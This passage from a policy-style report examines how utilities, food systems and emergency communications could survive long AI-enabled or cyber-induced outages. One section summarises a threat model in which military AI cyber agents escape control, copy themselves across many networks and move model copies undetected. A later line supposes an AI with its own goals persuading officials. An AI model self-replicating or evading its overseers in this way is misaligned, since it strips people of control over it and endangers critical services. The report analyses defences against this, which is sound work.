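In this model, an attacker can extend a three-day outage to 201 days without damaging any equipment. This is an extreme case, because real operators would not lose all their progress with each attack and would gradually find ways to shut the attacker out. But working in small, independent pieces helps whatever the exact numbers are, because later attacks do not undo the pieces already finished.

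A long blackout would also disrupt other services. Skinner cites a 2018 study by a US federal advisory council, which found that a hospital might be unable to operate even after its power returned if the water and sewage systems were still down. The council also found that too little was known about how long different services could keep running without electricity.

### The case for non-digital backups

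Utilities can prepare for long outages partly by having ways to work without computers. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that AI makes this old advice much more urgent. They focus on AI agents that governments might build to plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction. Governments would have reason to target electricity, fuel and water, because threatening to cut them off is a powerful way to coerce an enemy. Fear of falling behind rivals would also push governments to deploy the agents before testing them fully.

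Software that escapes control doesn't run out of fuel or ammunition, as an autonomous tank eventually would. If an agent copied itself across networks in many countries, defenders could never be certain that they had found every copy. Dubber and Lazar conclude that essential services need ways to operate when nobody can trust the networks. They recommend local control by human operators, non-digital copies of critical records, manual signalling systems and recovery procedures that work offline. Automation would remain the normal way to run these services.

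They expect some readers to find these measures backward and expensive. They reply that the backups are valuable because no attacker can reach them through a network, and that operators have neglected them because of cost, complexity and overconfidence in digital defences. This argument is reasonable, but they do not estimate what the backups would cost or how much a utility should spend.

Dubber and Lazar reply at greater length to doubts about whether the threat is real. One objection is that autonomous agents would be too fragile to work without supervision. They respond that computer networks are much more orderly than a physical battlefield, and that two simple programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world in 2017 and did more than $14 billion of damage even though neither could adapt. These examples support less than Dubber and Lazar need, because neither program caused a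 blackout lasting months.

Another objection is that copying large AI models would create so much network traffic that defenders would notice. The reply is that thieves have repeatedly moved hundreds of gigabytes out of well-defended organisations without being detected in time. The argument against relying on an international ban is that cyberweapons are cheap, easy to deny and hard to inspect, and that stolen code can spread in a way that uranium cannot.

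These replies make a runaway agent plausible, though in 2025 even Dubber and Lazar regarded reliable autonomous operation as a technical possibility rather than a fact. The case for manual backups doesn't depend on a runaway agent, since the water utilities that switched to manual operation in July 2026 were dealing with hackers who, as far as anyone knows, were human.

### Separation, manual control, spares and local power

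The first step in protecting a utility is usually to separate its networks. If a utility keeps its controllers off the internet and divides its internal network into sections, a hacker who enters one section cannot easily reach the rest. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA found that a contractor's remote connection can leave equipment exposed without the owner's knowledge. Simple physical barriers also help. On one manufacturer's controllers, staff can turn a switch by hand to block remote changes to the program.

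Manual operation can restore service while the computers are still unsafe to use. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and technicians drove to the substations and restored it by hand within about six hours. This requires people who know the equipment and can get to it. A utility that has automated its remote pumping stations may have too few operators to staff them around the clock, and those it has will tire after a week or two. Regular practice would reveal the shortage before an attack.

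Apart from preventing the damage, the only real protection against the loss of large transformers is to keep spares. A spare in a warehouse is safe from hackers, but moving it may require a special railway wagon and a clear route. Spare controllers are much cheaper, but they are useful only if the utility also keeps a clean copy of each program offline, since a new controller loaded with an altered program would repeat the fault.

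Diesel generators work well as local power sources until the fuel runs out, usually within days without a delivery. Solar panels need no fuel, and they would produce far more power after a cyberattack than during a nuclear winter. But many home solar systems switch off when the grid fails, unless they have equipment that lets them run alone. If thousands of systems take software updates from the same manufacturer, one attack on that manufacturer could make many of them fail at once.

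### Electricity from wood gas and heat from old ovens

Researchers at ALLFED have looked for sources of power and heat that would still work after fuel deliveries stopped. In one 2025 paper, they examined how people could modify ordinary cars to generate electricity from wood gas. When wood gets very hot with too little air to burn completely, it gives off a mixture of flammable gases, mainly carbon monoxide and hydrogen. A gasifier produces this mixture in a sealed metal container. The gas then passes through a cooler and a filter into the car's engine, which turns a generator. Hundreds of thousands of European vehicles ran on wood gas during the Second World War, when petrol was scarce.

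A rough calculation suggests that one car running a generator on wood could pump enough water in a 12-hour day to give about 22,000 people 20 litres each. Air-dried wood contains about 4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy per kilogram. If a fifth of that becomes electricity, a generator producing 10 kilowatts needs 12.5 kg of wood an hour, or 150 kg a day. Lifting a cubic metre of water by 50 metres takes about 0.27 kWh with a pump that wastes half its power, so the car could raise about 440 cubic metres a day. People would still need a way to treat and distribute the water.

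Generating electricity with wood-fueled cars has several practical limits. A car's own alternator produces only a kilowatt or two, so each car would need a separate generator, and these would be scarce after a disaster. Tar from the wood can foul the engine if the filter is poor. Gasifiers also produce carbon monoxide, which makes them dangerous to run indoors. Somebody also has to cut, dry and chop the wood. Even so, one car could be very useful to a town that has a working well pump but no power for it.

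Another ALLFED study shows that people can convert a household oven into a wood-burning stove to heat a room. This could matter to billions of people in cold climates, since most gas boilers and heat pumps stop working without electricity. An oven is already a metal box with a door, but a fire inside it needs an air supply and a flue to carry smoke out of the building. A bad conversion could poison a family or burn down the house. Many flats have no safe route for a flue, so their residents would do better to share a heated room elsewhere.

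Heating would use up wood much faster than generating electricity would. A household that needs an average of 2 kilowatts to keep one room warm would burn 1 kg of wood an hour, or 24 kg a day, if half the wood's energy reached the room. The 22,000 people whose water supply needs 150 kg of wood a day would burn around 210 tonnes a day for heat, if they lived in households of two or three. A town near a forest might manage this for one winter, but a large city could not. Insulation, warm clothes and shared rooms would probably save more lives in a city than stoves.

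### What nuclear winter planning adds

Nuclear winter planning would help people live through a long outage, but it would do little to prevent or shorten one.

| Defence | What nuclear winter planning supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Separated networks | Almost nothing | Disconnected controllers and divided networks |
| Manual operation | A general interest in simple methods | Trained staff and regular practice at each utility |
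| Spare equipment | A reason to stock transformers, since nuclear weapons can also disable grids | The transformers, and offline copies of controller programs |
| Grid restart | Almost nothing | Plans to restart in islands while an attacker is still active |
| Local power and heat | Designs for wood gas and stoves | Generators, gasifiers and people who have built one |

Even in the last row, most of the existing work is research. A town cannot download a published design after the networks fail, so the design would be much more valuable with printed instructions and a few local mechanics who have already built a gasifier. Both would cost little, and they would be as useful after an AI-enabled attack as in a nuclear winter because neither depends on the grid.

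The best backup power differs between the two disasters. A planner who considered only nuclear winter might avoid solar panels because of the dim light and buy diesel generators, which would stop within days if a cyberattack also cut off fuel deliveries. Solar panels with batteries would be better for a cyberattack. For a clinic or water pump that has to keep running in either disaster, a small solar system combined with an engine that can burn wood gas would be safer than a larger system of either kind alone.

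## Food after a long loss of electricity and industry

Backup generators can keep a clinic or a well pump running, but they cannot replace refineries, fertiliser plants and refrigerated warehouses. No known cyberattack has come close to causing a worldwide loss of electricity and industry lasting a year or more. If such a loss occurred while sunlight stayed normal, crops would still grow, but yields would probably fall by a third to a half. The most dangerous time would be the first few months, when silos would still hold grain but there would be almost no normal way of getting it to cities.

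### The first days

Payments and fuel sales would stop almost immediately, because card terminals, tills and the pumps at filling stations all need electricity. Shops can cope with this briefly. On the day of Chile's 2025 blackout, economic transactions fell by about 35%, but customers made up nearly half of the decline over the next four days, according to Gonzales, Ito and Reguant. Many had postponed their purchases, but people cannot postpone buying food for long.

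Chilled food would start to spoil the same day. A closed household fridge keeps food safe for about four hours, and a full freezer for about two days. Farms would suffer too. *Risk factors threatening the sustainability of crop farming in South Africa* describes the damage to refrigerated storage, irrigation and poultry sheds from planned outages, which the country's electricity company imposed because it could not meet demand. Some farms turned to generators, but the fuel was too expensive for this to be a lasting solution. After a worldwide failure, there might be no fuel to buy.

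Taps would run dry as water towers and tanks emptied, within a day or two in many cities. Lorries could keep running on the fuel already in their tanks and depots, but refineries and pipelines would have stopped. DomPrep, an American journal on disaster preparedness, estimates that essential goods and services would be at risk by about the third day.

These failures would also delay repairs. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how a large blackout would shut down phones, water utilities, and oil and gas extraction. That would stop deliveries of the spare parts engineers need to repair the grid. *Blackout and supply chains* (Ivanov, 2022) treats a blackout as a special kind of disruption because it shuts down several parts of the supply chain at once. When only one supplier fails, a supermarket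 can usually buy from another.

### Sabotaged freezers in Europe

Hackers can also spoil food without attacking the power grid. In October 2026 they took over refrigeration controls in hundreds of shops in France, Belgium and the Netherlands. The Paris prosecutor's office counted around 700 victims (Martin, 2026, *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*). A second wave on 2 November affected at least half a dozen countries, including more than 50 shops in Belgium. One Swedish supermarket said that hackers had set its fridges and freezers to 50°C (ABC News, 2026, *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know*). The attacks spoiled tonnes of food, at a cost of millions of dollars.

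Nobody has publicly identified the hackers. They did not need advanced AI, since many of the controllers were old, connected directly to the internet and still using default passwords. At a butcher's shop in Athens, someone set a unit to 150°C. A technician took two hours to regain control of it, and the meat did not spoil. The staff then switched off the unit's Wi-Fi.

The attacks are weak evidence about famine, because the shops still had electricity, roads and working suppliers. They are more useful for deciding what to stockpile. A cyberattack could spoil a city's frozen emergency food overnight, but it could not spoil stored rice.

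### Weeks compared with a year

In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) built a model that links the power grid, liquid fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce, and estimates how their failure would reduce the food supply over time. They checked it against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. According to Chatham House, a British policy institute, one lasted from 7 to 14 March, affected all 23 states, and disrupted water, public transport, shops and oil production.

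They then modelled two disasters in the United States. After a cyberattack that took a few weeks or months to repair, people would eat much less, but everyone would probably still get enough calories if they shared the food fairly. If an electromagnetic pulse disabled the grid across most of the mainland for a year, it could cause famine.

Fair sharing is a big assumption when shops cannot take payments and lorries cannot refuel. Venezuela's blackouts are also limited evidence, since they were much shorter than a year and the country was already in an economic crisis. But the difference between the two cases is plausible, because the world's food stocks would last for months, and an outage that continued through planting would also damage the next harvest.

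### The next harvest

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated what would happen to wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which supply 57% of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into squares about 9 km across and examined how yields vary with the use of nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. For each crop, they fitted an equation of this form:

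ln(yield) = a + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigation + b₄ × machinery + climate and soil terms

Because of the logarithm, a change in any input changes the yield by a percentage rather than a fixed number of tonnes. The researchers then reduced the inputs to what farmers might have after the catastrophe and recalculated the yield in every square.

Stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides would reduce the loss in the first year. Agriculture uses oil products equivalent to about 111 million tonnes of oil a year, and about 147 million tonnes of diesel are stored above ground, so tractors could keep working if farmers got most of it. Leftover fertiliser would cover about 12% of normal use, and the researchers assumed a similar share for pesticides. Irrigation that depends on powered pumps would stop immediately.

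From the second year, the main source of added nitrogen would be manure from working cattle. Each animal would produce about 40 kg of nitrogen a year, which is 8 kg per hectare if there is one animal for every 5 hectares. Farmers now use roughly 70 kg of synthetic nitrogen on an average hectare of cropland.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss after stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
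| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Regions that farm most intensively would lose the most, up to 75% in Central Europe. Most of Africa would lose much less because many farmers there already use few of these inputs. The review by García Martínez and colleagues puts wheat's loss without any inputs at 37%, but that figure is for the first year.

Places that use a lot of fertiliser often have better seed and more experienced advisers too, so the equation may overstate fertiliser's effect. It also gave the odd result that rice yields would be over 10% higher without pesticides.

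But the researchers expect real losses to exceed their estimates, mainly because they had no suitable data on seed, crop varieties or farmers' skills. Most maize grows from hybrid seed, which farmers buy every year because saved seed gives a poorer crop. If the seed companies stopped working, there might not be enough traditional seed to plant all of today's fields. A seed reserve would therefore be valuable, and it could be fairly small because a hectare of maize needs only about 20 kg of seed.

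### Farming with cattle and scrap

The idea that people could feed themselves through such a disaster is about ten years old. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) estimated a 60% loss in yields, based on harvests before modern industry. Japanese rice yields in 1870 were about 40% below the world average in 2000, and American wheat yields in 1860 were about 70% below it. Modern farmers might do better because they understand fertiliser and pests, or worse because few people now know how to farm by hand.

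Redirecting feed and fuel crops to people would again add about 70% to the crop food that remains. After a 45% loss, which is closer to Moersdorf's figures, people would have 94% of the food they now get from crops (0.55 × 1.70). After a 60% loss, they would have 68% (0.40 × 1.70).

Cole and colleagues are more optimistic, estimating that farms could still meet 115% of people's food needs. Their figure is higher partly because they assume people would halve food waste, and partly because they compare supply with what people need instead of what people now eat. Their estimate of current food production is rough because they get it by doubling the grain harvest.

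Ethanol plants and large feedlots would stop working without power, which would automatically free some crops for people to eat. The maize that the United States turned into ethanol in 2022 contained enough calories for about 600 million people.

Farmers would need simple tools before the diesel ran out. Cole and colleagues suggest making ploughs from wood or from iron dug out of landfills, but scrapped cars would often be a more convenient source of metal, and their wheels and axles would make good carts. During the Depression, Canadians who could not afford petrol took the engines out of their cars and used horses to pull the cars.

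The world has about 1.4 billion cattle, which would be plenty to pull ploughs if they could all work. That is one for every 1.2 hectares of cultivated land, compared with a typical one for every 7.4 hectares before industrialization. But the total includes dairy cows that have never worn a yoke, and most cattle owners have never trained a working animal. The best time for them to learn would be the first year, while tractors still ran.

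To replace synthetic nitrogen, farmers could plant more beans, peas and peanuts, whose roots host bacteria that take nitrogen from the air. Composted human and animal waste would return some nutrients to the soil. Ash from burning landfill wood would be rich in potassium but low in phosphorus.

### Storing food and cleaning water

Grain keeps for years without refrigeration if it stays dry and rats cannot reach it. In damp regions, many farmers now use gas or electric dryers after the harvest. Without dryers, they could leave maize to dry on the stalk and then store it in open-sided cribs, as farmers used to. Meat would be a more urgent problem, because people would have to slaughter animals they could no longer feed. Cole and colleagues propose drying the meat over wood fires.

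Boiling makes water safe but uses a lot of wood. Heating a litre from 20°C to boiling takes about 0.09 kWh, and only around 15% of the energy in an open fire reaches the pot. At 4 kWh per kilogram of wood, boiling three litres a day for each of a million people would take about 470 tonnes of wood a day. Since the sun would still be shining, people could instead disinfect clear water by leaving it in transparent plastic bottles for six hours in full sunlight, or two days under cloud. Small doses of household bleach would also work while supplies lasted.

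At a 2018 workshop on such disasters, Denkenberger pointed out that people could also make soap from animal fat and ash. Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Non food needs if industry is disabled* that needs such as water, sanitation, shelter and health could be met for nearly everyone in the short and medium term. Their conclusion is about what is technically possible, and a city that had made no plans could still have a cholera outbreak within weeks.

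### Feeding a city of one million

A city of one million people who each need 2,100 kcal a day would need 600 tonnes of grain a day. Grain provides about 3,500 kcal per kilogram, so each person would need 0.6 kg.

Cole and colleagues estimate that homes, shops and warehouses hold about a month of food at crisis levels of consumption. For this city, that would be 18,000 tonnes. If a quarter of it spoiled, the rest would last 22 days, or until day 35 if 300 tonnes a day began to arrive after day 10. In that second case, the city would have about five weeks to build up to the full 600 tonnes a day.

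The table shows what this would take if the grain were in silos 100 km away. It assumes that a lorry makes one round trip a day and that animals cover 20 km a day, so their round trip takes ten days.

| Transport | Load | Loads arriving each day | Vehicles in use at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel lorry | 20 tonnes | 30 | 30 |
| Road cart with two oxen | 1 tonne | 600 | 6,000 |
| Rail wagon with two oxen | 10 tonnes | 60 | 600 |
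| Canal boat with one horse | 30 tonnes | 20 | 200 |

*Moving 600 tonnes of grain a day over 100 km, with illustrative loads.*

No city could assemble 6,000 ox carts in five weeks. At the workshop, Denkenberger suggested using cattle to pull single wagons along railway lines. This would be much more practical, as would using canals where they exist.

But the lorries would need little fuel. At 33 litres per 100 km, thirty of them would use about 2,000 litres of diesel a day, or 730,000 litres a year. A year's diesel would weigh around 600 tonnes, the same as one day's grain, and would be enough to deliver 219,000 tonnes of food. Denkenberger estimates that storing a year's food for everyone in the world would cost trillions of dollars, so a protected diesel reserve with a hand pump would be a far cheaper way to prepare.

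Such a reserve would have limits. Diesel deteriorates, so somebody would have to use and replace it regularly. The lorries would probably start after a cyberattack on the grid, but this is less certain after an electromagnetic pulse. Many large cities are also much more than 100 km from enough spare grain.

### Moving people instead

The city could also reduce the food it needs to bring in. If a quarter of its people moved to farming areas, it would need 450 tonnes a day instead of 600, and the farms would gain workers. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest planning for this in advance. People who left without a plan might find no shelter or clean water, and farmers might not welcome them.

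Cole and colleagues also considered moving people between continents. The table sets their estimates beside the yield losses from Moersdorf and colleagues.

| Region | Yield loss (Moersdorf) | Food per person a day (Cole) | Months of stored food (Cole) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 48% | 5,500 kcal | 9.7 |
| Oceania | 48% | 7,400 kcal | 13.2 |
| South America | 44% | 3,300 kcal | 5.0 |
| Europe | 44% | 1,300 kcal | 6.9 |
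| Asia | 32% | 2,200 kcal | 3.4 |
| Africa | 26% | 1,800 kcal | 1.7 |

*Yield losses are for the years after stocks run out, except for Asia and Africa, where they are averages over both phases.*

Africa's farms depend least on industry and would have the smallest yield loss, but Africa also has the least stored food and would not have enough to eat. North America would lose nearly half its yields and still have a large food surplus.

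Cole and colleagues therefore proposed moving 280 million people out of Europe and 160 million out of Africa, mostly to North America, in ships fitted with sails. For Europe, they assumed that current yields are seven times the pre-industrial level, so a return to that level would be a loss of about 86%. With Moersdorf's average loss of 44%, Europe would have about four times as much food as they assumed, and most of those 280 million people could probably stay.

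Getting other countries to accept 440 million migrants during a worldwide emergency would be harder than finding the shipping capacity to move them, and Cole and colleagues deliberately left politics out. An adult weighs about a third as much as the grain they eat in a year, so moving people once would use less shipping capacity than bringing them food every year. Sending grain would probably meet less political resistance, but normal trade would already be failing. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modelled food trade after nuclear war and after infrastructure loss, and found that either would be catastrophic, although nuclear war would be worse.

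### Which nuclear winter foods would still work

| Preparation | Value with sunlight but without industry |
|---|---|
| Single-cell protein, synthetic fats and sugar from wood | None, because the factories need power |
| Moving cold-tolerant crops to the tropics | Unnecessary, because the climate is normal |
| Plastic greenhouses | Low, because most staple crops can grow outdoors |
| Seaweed | Good near suitable coasts |
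| Protein from leaves | Modest, because production is slow by hand |
| Fishing | Low in calories, but useful for protein |
| Food stocks, rationing and redirected feed grain | High, if people can move the grain |

Factory-made foods would be the biggest loss. In a nuclear winter, synthetic fats made from oil could supply 8% to 17% of the world's calorie needs, and paper mills could be converted to make sugar from wood.

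Crops would not need to tolerate cold, but potatoes would still be worth planting because they produce a lot of calories per hectare. The seed and training that governments had prepared for crop relocation might therefore have some use.

Seaweed would be easier to process than in a nuclear winter, because people in sunny places could dry it outdoors instead of burning coal. They would still need rope, which mostly comes from factories, so coastal communities would have to store some in advance or make it from plant fibre.

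Villages could also extract protein by crushing leaves, heating the juice and collecting the curds. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that protein from crop residues in Nigeria could feed between 3.9 and 18.1 million people, though they think this is probably an upper limit. The product tastes bitter and takes a lot of work to make, and some leaves are toxic. Fishing now provides less than 2% of the calories people need but about 7% of the protein, and small boats could continue to catch some fish.

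Of the preparations for nuclear winter, stocks and ration plans carry over best to AI catastrophes, but only if they work without computers. A plan that depends on payment cards or an online database of households would fail in the first hour of an outage. For each city, officials could keep paper ration cards and a printed list of the silos and diesel tanks within 100 km, with the names of the people who can open them.

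## Emergency communications when networks fail or cannot be trusted

Even with a printed list of silos, lorry drivers need someone to tell them which silo still has grain. Communications can fail in two ways. A network can go down because its masts and exchanges have no power, or it can keep working but carry forged orders and cloned voices that send drivers to the wrong place. Nuclear winter plans deal mainly with the first problem, and backup radios are a good answer to it. Backup radios do very little to prevent forgery, because a forger can use them too.

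### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Shortly after 12:30 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within about 90 seconds. Restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. The official investigation, *28 April 2025 Blackout* by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, attributes the collapse to many interacting technical problems, including gaps in voltage control. ENTSO-E's chair said nothing in its findings indicated a cyberattack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. The blackout is still a good test of communications, because a mast without electricity stops working whatever caused the outage.

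Most mobile masts have backup batteries. In Portugal these last two to eight hours, according to *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, a comparison of the country's networks by engineers at the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC. During the blackout, small urban sites with no backup failed at once, and the rest failed as their batteries ran down. In Spain, about 12% of users on the worst-affected network had no service after two hours, according to GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body.

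Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used phone signal data to track the failure in Portugal, where more than one user in three had no service at the evening peak. At worst, MEO, which had large batteries at many sites, lost service for about 16% of its users, compared with nearly 30% for NOS, almost 70% for Vodafone and more than 90% for DIGI. DIGI's users also had trouble for more than a day, which Kehoe thinks points to a failure in the network's central equipment. If so, bigger batteries at its masts would not have been enough.

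All the operators tried to make their batteries last longer by switching off 5G, whose radios draw two to three times as much power as a basic 4G radio. Even so, many people whose phones showed a signal could not get through. The masts were crowded, partly because home internet had failed and people had moved to mobile. Science Media Centre Spain explains that a message also has to pass through a lot of other equipment on its way to the recipient, all of which needs power. Most of the internet, including the data centres and main routers, kept running, but millions of people could not reach it. Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out* found that traffic at internet exchange points fell by 33% to 70% and then settled at about its usual overnight level.

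FM radio had no apparent failures, mainly because it needs few sites. The public station Antena 1 covers Portugal with about 40 transmitters, and the main ones have generators. A mobile operator may need up to 5,000 stations. SIRESP, the radio network that Portugal's police and firefighters use, has 550 base stations with batteries but only about two dozen mobile generators, and it worked poorly once the batteries ran out.

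In a survey by CIS, Spain's public polling institute, 62.1% of respondents listened to the radio on the day of the blackout, and 49.6% already had a battery radio (*88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout*, 2025). At around 6 pm, one in four people over the age of 14 was listening, most of them on transistor sets, according to audience figures quoted in Cridland's *Emergency radio listening*. RedTech's *Radio shines in the blackout* describes surveys commissioned by Spanish broadcasters, in which about a third of listeners used a car radio.

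The SWLing Post's *Blackout in Europe* (2025) reports that Spain's international shortwave service went off the air during the blackout. A shortwave radio in Madrid could still have picked up stations in countries that had power, which is the main advantage of long-range reception.

### Four hours, 72 hours and longer

Portugal's communications regulator, Anacom, found that calls to the emergency number 112 were very difficult from fixed lines but still worked wherever at least one mobile network was running. It recommended more than one route for these calls and better public warnings, according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025). Portugal Resident's *Future power blackouts* adds that Anacom also wanted minimum backup times for emergency power. A parliamentary group went further in an April 2026 draft report, recommending at least 72 hours of backup power at the most critical facilities,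 a review of SIRESP's design, and a public alert system that does not depend on commercial networks, according to Lusa's *Working group calls for 72-hour energy autonomy after a blackout* (2026).

Spain chose a shorter target for mobile phones. Operators will have to maintain coverage for 75% of the population for four hours, a requirement phased in over three years, according to the press release *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (2026) from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública. Regional management centres must last 12 hours and national control centres 24. Telecompaper's *Spain to require anti-blackout batteries guaranteeing 75% mobile coverage* reports that the government first proposed 85% but lowered the figure after consulting operators and the regulator. An impact assessment of the earlier draft, *Memoria del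 análisis de impacto normativo del proyecto de Real Decreto* (2025), estimated that it would cost companies €51 million to €73 million. The decree was close to approval in late October 2026, according to El Español's *El nuevo decreto anti-apagones permitirá que las 'telecos' compartan con las torreras* (2026).

Four hours is a quarter of the time Spain took to restore its power in 2025. The rule would usefully let people call an ambulance or find their children, but it would make almost no difference in an outage of several weeks. The same is true of the 72-hour household kit that the European Commission recommends, except that its suggested contents include a battery radio or torch (Euronews, 2026), and a radio can be useful for much longer than three days.

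INESC TEC estimates that a small FM receiver can run for up to 50 hours on two batteries. A large transmitter site that drew 30 kilowatts would burn roughly 10 litres of diesel an hour. If it broadcast all day, a 500-litre tank, the largest that Portugal now allows, would last two days. If it broadcast four 15-minute bulletins a day at fixed times, the tank would last 50 days, and the listener's batteries could last as long. The parliamentary group wants to raise the fuel limit, noting that some European countries allow 3,000 litres. Broadcasting only short bulletins on a published timetable would keep the site on air for more days than the larger tank would, at no cost.

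### Comparing the fallbacks

Broadcasting reaches everyone but carries no replies, so a government trying to feed a country also needs some two-way links to hear from its towns.

| System | Range | Capacity | Power | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM broadcaster and battery radios | Tens of km per transmitter | One programme for any number of listeners | Under 0.3 W for the receiver, tens of kW for a large transmitter | Generator fuel and a link from the studio |
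| Amateur shortwave | Hundreds to thousands of km | One conversation, or tens to a few thousand bits per second | 10–20 W to listen, 200–300 W to send | A skilled operator, a long aerial and good conditions in the upper atmosphere |
| Government emergency radio | National while its stations are linked | Many group calls and short data messages | About 2 W for a handset | Hundreds of base stations and a control centre |
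| Satellite phone | Most of the world, outdoors | One call, or a few thousand bits per second | A few hours of talk per charge | Satellites, ground stations and a working account |
| Satellite to ordinary phone | Where an operator offers it | Mostly texts and light data | The phone's battery | Satellites, ground stations and usually the mobile operator's central network |
| Short-range mesh radios | A few km per hop in towns, more from hilltops | About 1,000 bits per second, shared | Well under 1 W | Enough neighbours with the same radios |
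| Courier with printed pages | 50–100 km a day by bicycle | Thousands of pages | Food | Passable roads and a supply of paper |

*Typical figures. Terrain and equipment change them a good deal.*

Satellite links depend on systems on the ground. On the morning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems by sending commands through the operator's management network, without damaging the satellite. Satellite services for ordinary phones often rely on the mobile operator too, so an attack on that operator's central systems could cut off both its masts and its satellite service.

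Shortwave radio needs little infrastructure. Its signals bounce off electrically charged layers high in the atmosphere, so two stations can talk across a continent with no equipment between them. Each station can run on a car battery and a solar panel. High-altitude nuclear explosions can disturb those layers for hours or days, but a cyberattack cannot affect them. Shortwave stations prepared for a nuclear war might therefore work better in an AI catastrophe.

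Amateur radio operators can also end up relying on the internet. Many send email by radio through a system called Winlink, which normally passes messages to a station with an internet connection. Winlink also has a radio-only mode, but operators need to have set it up and practised using it beforehand. The number of operators may be growing. Barlavento reports that Anacom received 40 requests for amateur radio exams in the first week of May 2025, compared with about 45 in a normal month.

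### How much a slow link can carry

Digital shortwave links are often very slow, but text is small. A page of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits each, is 16,000 bits. Over a link that carries 300 bits per second, it takes

16,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 53 seconds

If interference forces the operator to send everything twice, the page takes under two minutes. A regional office could broadcast that page to 100 towns at once. Each town could then answer with 200 characters about its grain, water and fuel, and all 100 answers would take about nine minutes, plus the time to switch between stations.

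The same link is too slow for large files. A 3-megabyte photograph would take 22 hours to send, and a ration register with 50 characters for each of a million people would take 15 days. Each town therefore needs to have its own part of the register on paper before the disaster.

A cyclist who takes five hours to carry 1,000 different pages over 50 km delivers nearly 900 bits per second, three times as much as the radio, but the recipient has to wait five hours for the first page. Planners could therefore send long documents, such as planting guides and repair manuals, on paper in advance and reserve the radio for short messages that refer to them, such as "Follow page 12 from tomorrow", which takes about a second to send.

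### Forgeries during the blackout

As networks failed in Spain and Portugal, false stories spread through those that still worked. Twenty-three minutes after the power failed, someone posted text from a supposed CNN article in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, blamed a Russian cyberattack. The Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es established that both the article and her statement were fabricated (*Disinformation about the blackout went around the world*). Several large news outlets then reported that Portugal's grid operator had blamed a "rare atmospheric phenomenon", which the operator denied ever saying (Euronews, 2025).

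Radio spread some of this too. According to EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, one host suggested that the cause might be an "induced atmospheric vibration", and stations guessed that the outage would last anywhere from 10 hours to more than a week. Listeners without the internet could not check these claims. Essential Business' *First posts blaming Russia for April 28 blackout came from Portugal* reports that researchers at the Lisbon university ISCTE partly blame the authorities, because weak official communication in the first hours left a gap for rumours to fill. In a CIS survey, 59.6% of Spaniards said the government had given them too little information.

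In a later survey, 70% of Spaniards had believed at least one false explanation for the blackout, according to Monzón (2025). A group that campaigns against climate disinformation commissioned the survey, and it is easy to believe one wrong explanation for a complicated grid failure. A CIS poll taken within days of the blackout found that 26.6% thought someone had caused it deliberately.

The lies seem to have done little practical harm. In the CIS survey, 88.2% of respondents said that those around them had behaved well, and 78% said they had not been afraid. But the forgeries were about why the power had failed, and hardly any told people to do something. A false order to evacuate, or a false report that the tap water was poisoned, could have done much more harm. The outage also ended within a day, so nobody had to decide whether a rationing notice was real.

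### Cloned voices and officials who do not exist

The forgers of April 2025 apparently did not use AI. With it, they could have produced the message in von der Leyen's voice and answered questions.

The FBI warned in May 2025 that impostors had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials since April. Many of their targets were current or former officials. In June, someone imitated the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal. US officials said the attempts failed and were not very sophisticated, but the attempts still show that an impostor with ordinary tools could get a message to people who run governments.

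Listening carefully is a poor defence against voice clones. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played pairs of recordings to volunteers, who judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a single voice was artificial, they recognised clones only about 60% of the time. A noisy radio link would make clones harder to detect, because it hides the small flaws that might reveal them.

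Broadcasters are vulnerable too. In November 2025 the US communications regulator, the FCC, warned that hackers had taken over badly secured equipment that links studios to transmitters and used it to broadcast false emergency tones and obscene material. Listeners can easily recognise a prank like this, but they would not easily recognise a fake broadcast in which a familiar newsreader calmly announces a new collection point for food.

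AI matters here mostly because of scale. An AI system could call 100 mayors in the same minute, each in the voice of a regional official the mayor knows, while a person can call only one at a time and has to know something about the town. A system with goals of its own might also be very persuasive. Impersonation would be easier during real confusion. Skinner describes a series of technology failures in the United States in November 2026 that officials said showed no sign of being connected or malicious. The activist Laura Loomer alleged without evidence that foreign adversaries were behind them and urged people to keep cash.

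### Checking a message without the internet

Phones and browsers automatically check a website's identity, relying on companies that vouch for it. Without those companies, people have to arrange their own ways to verify each other's identity before the disaster, while they can still meet.

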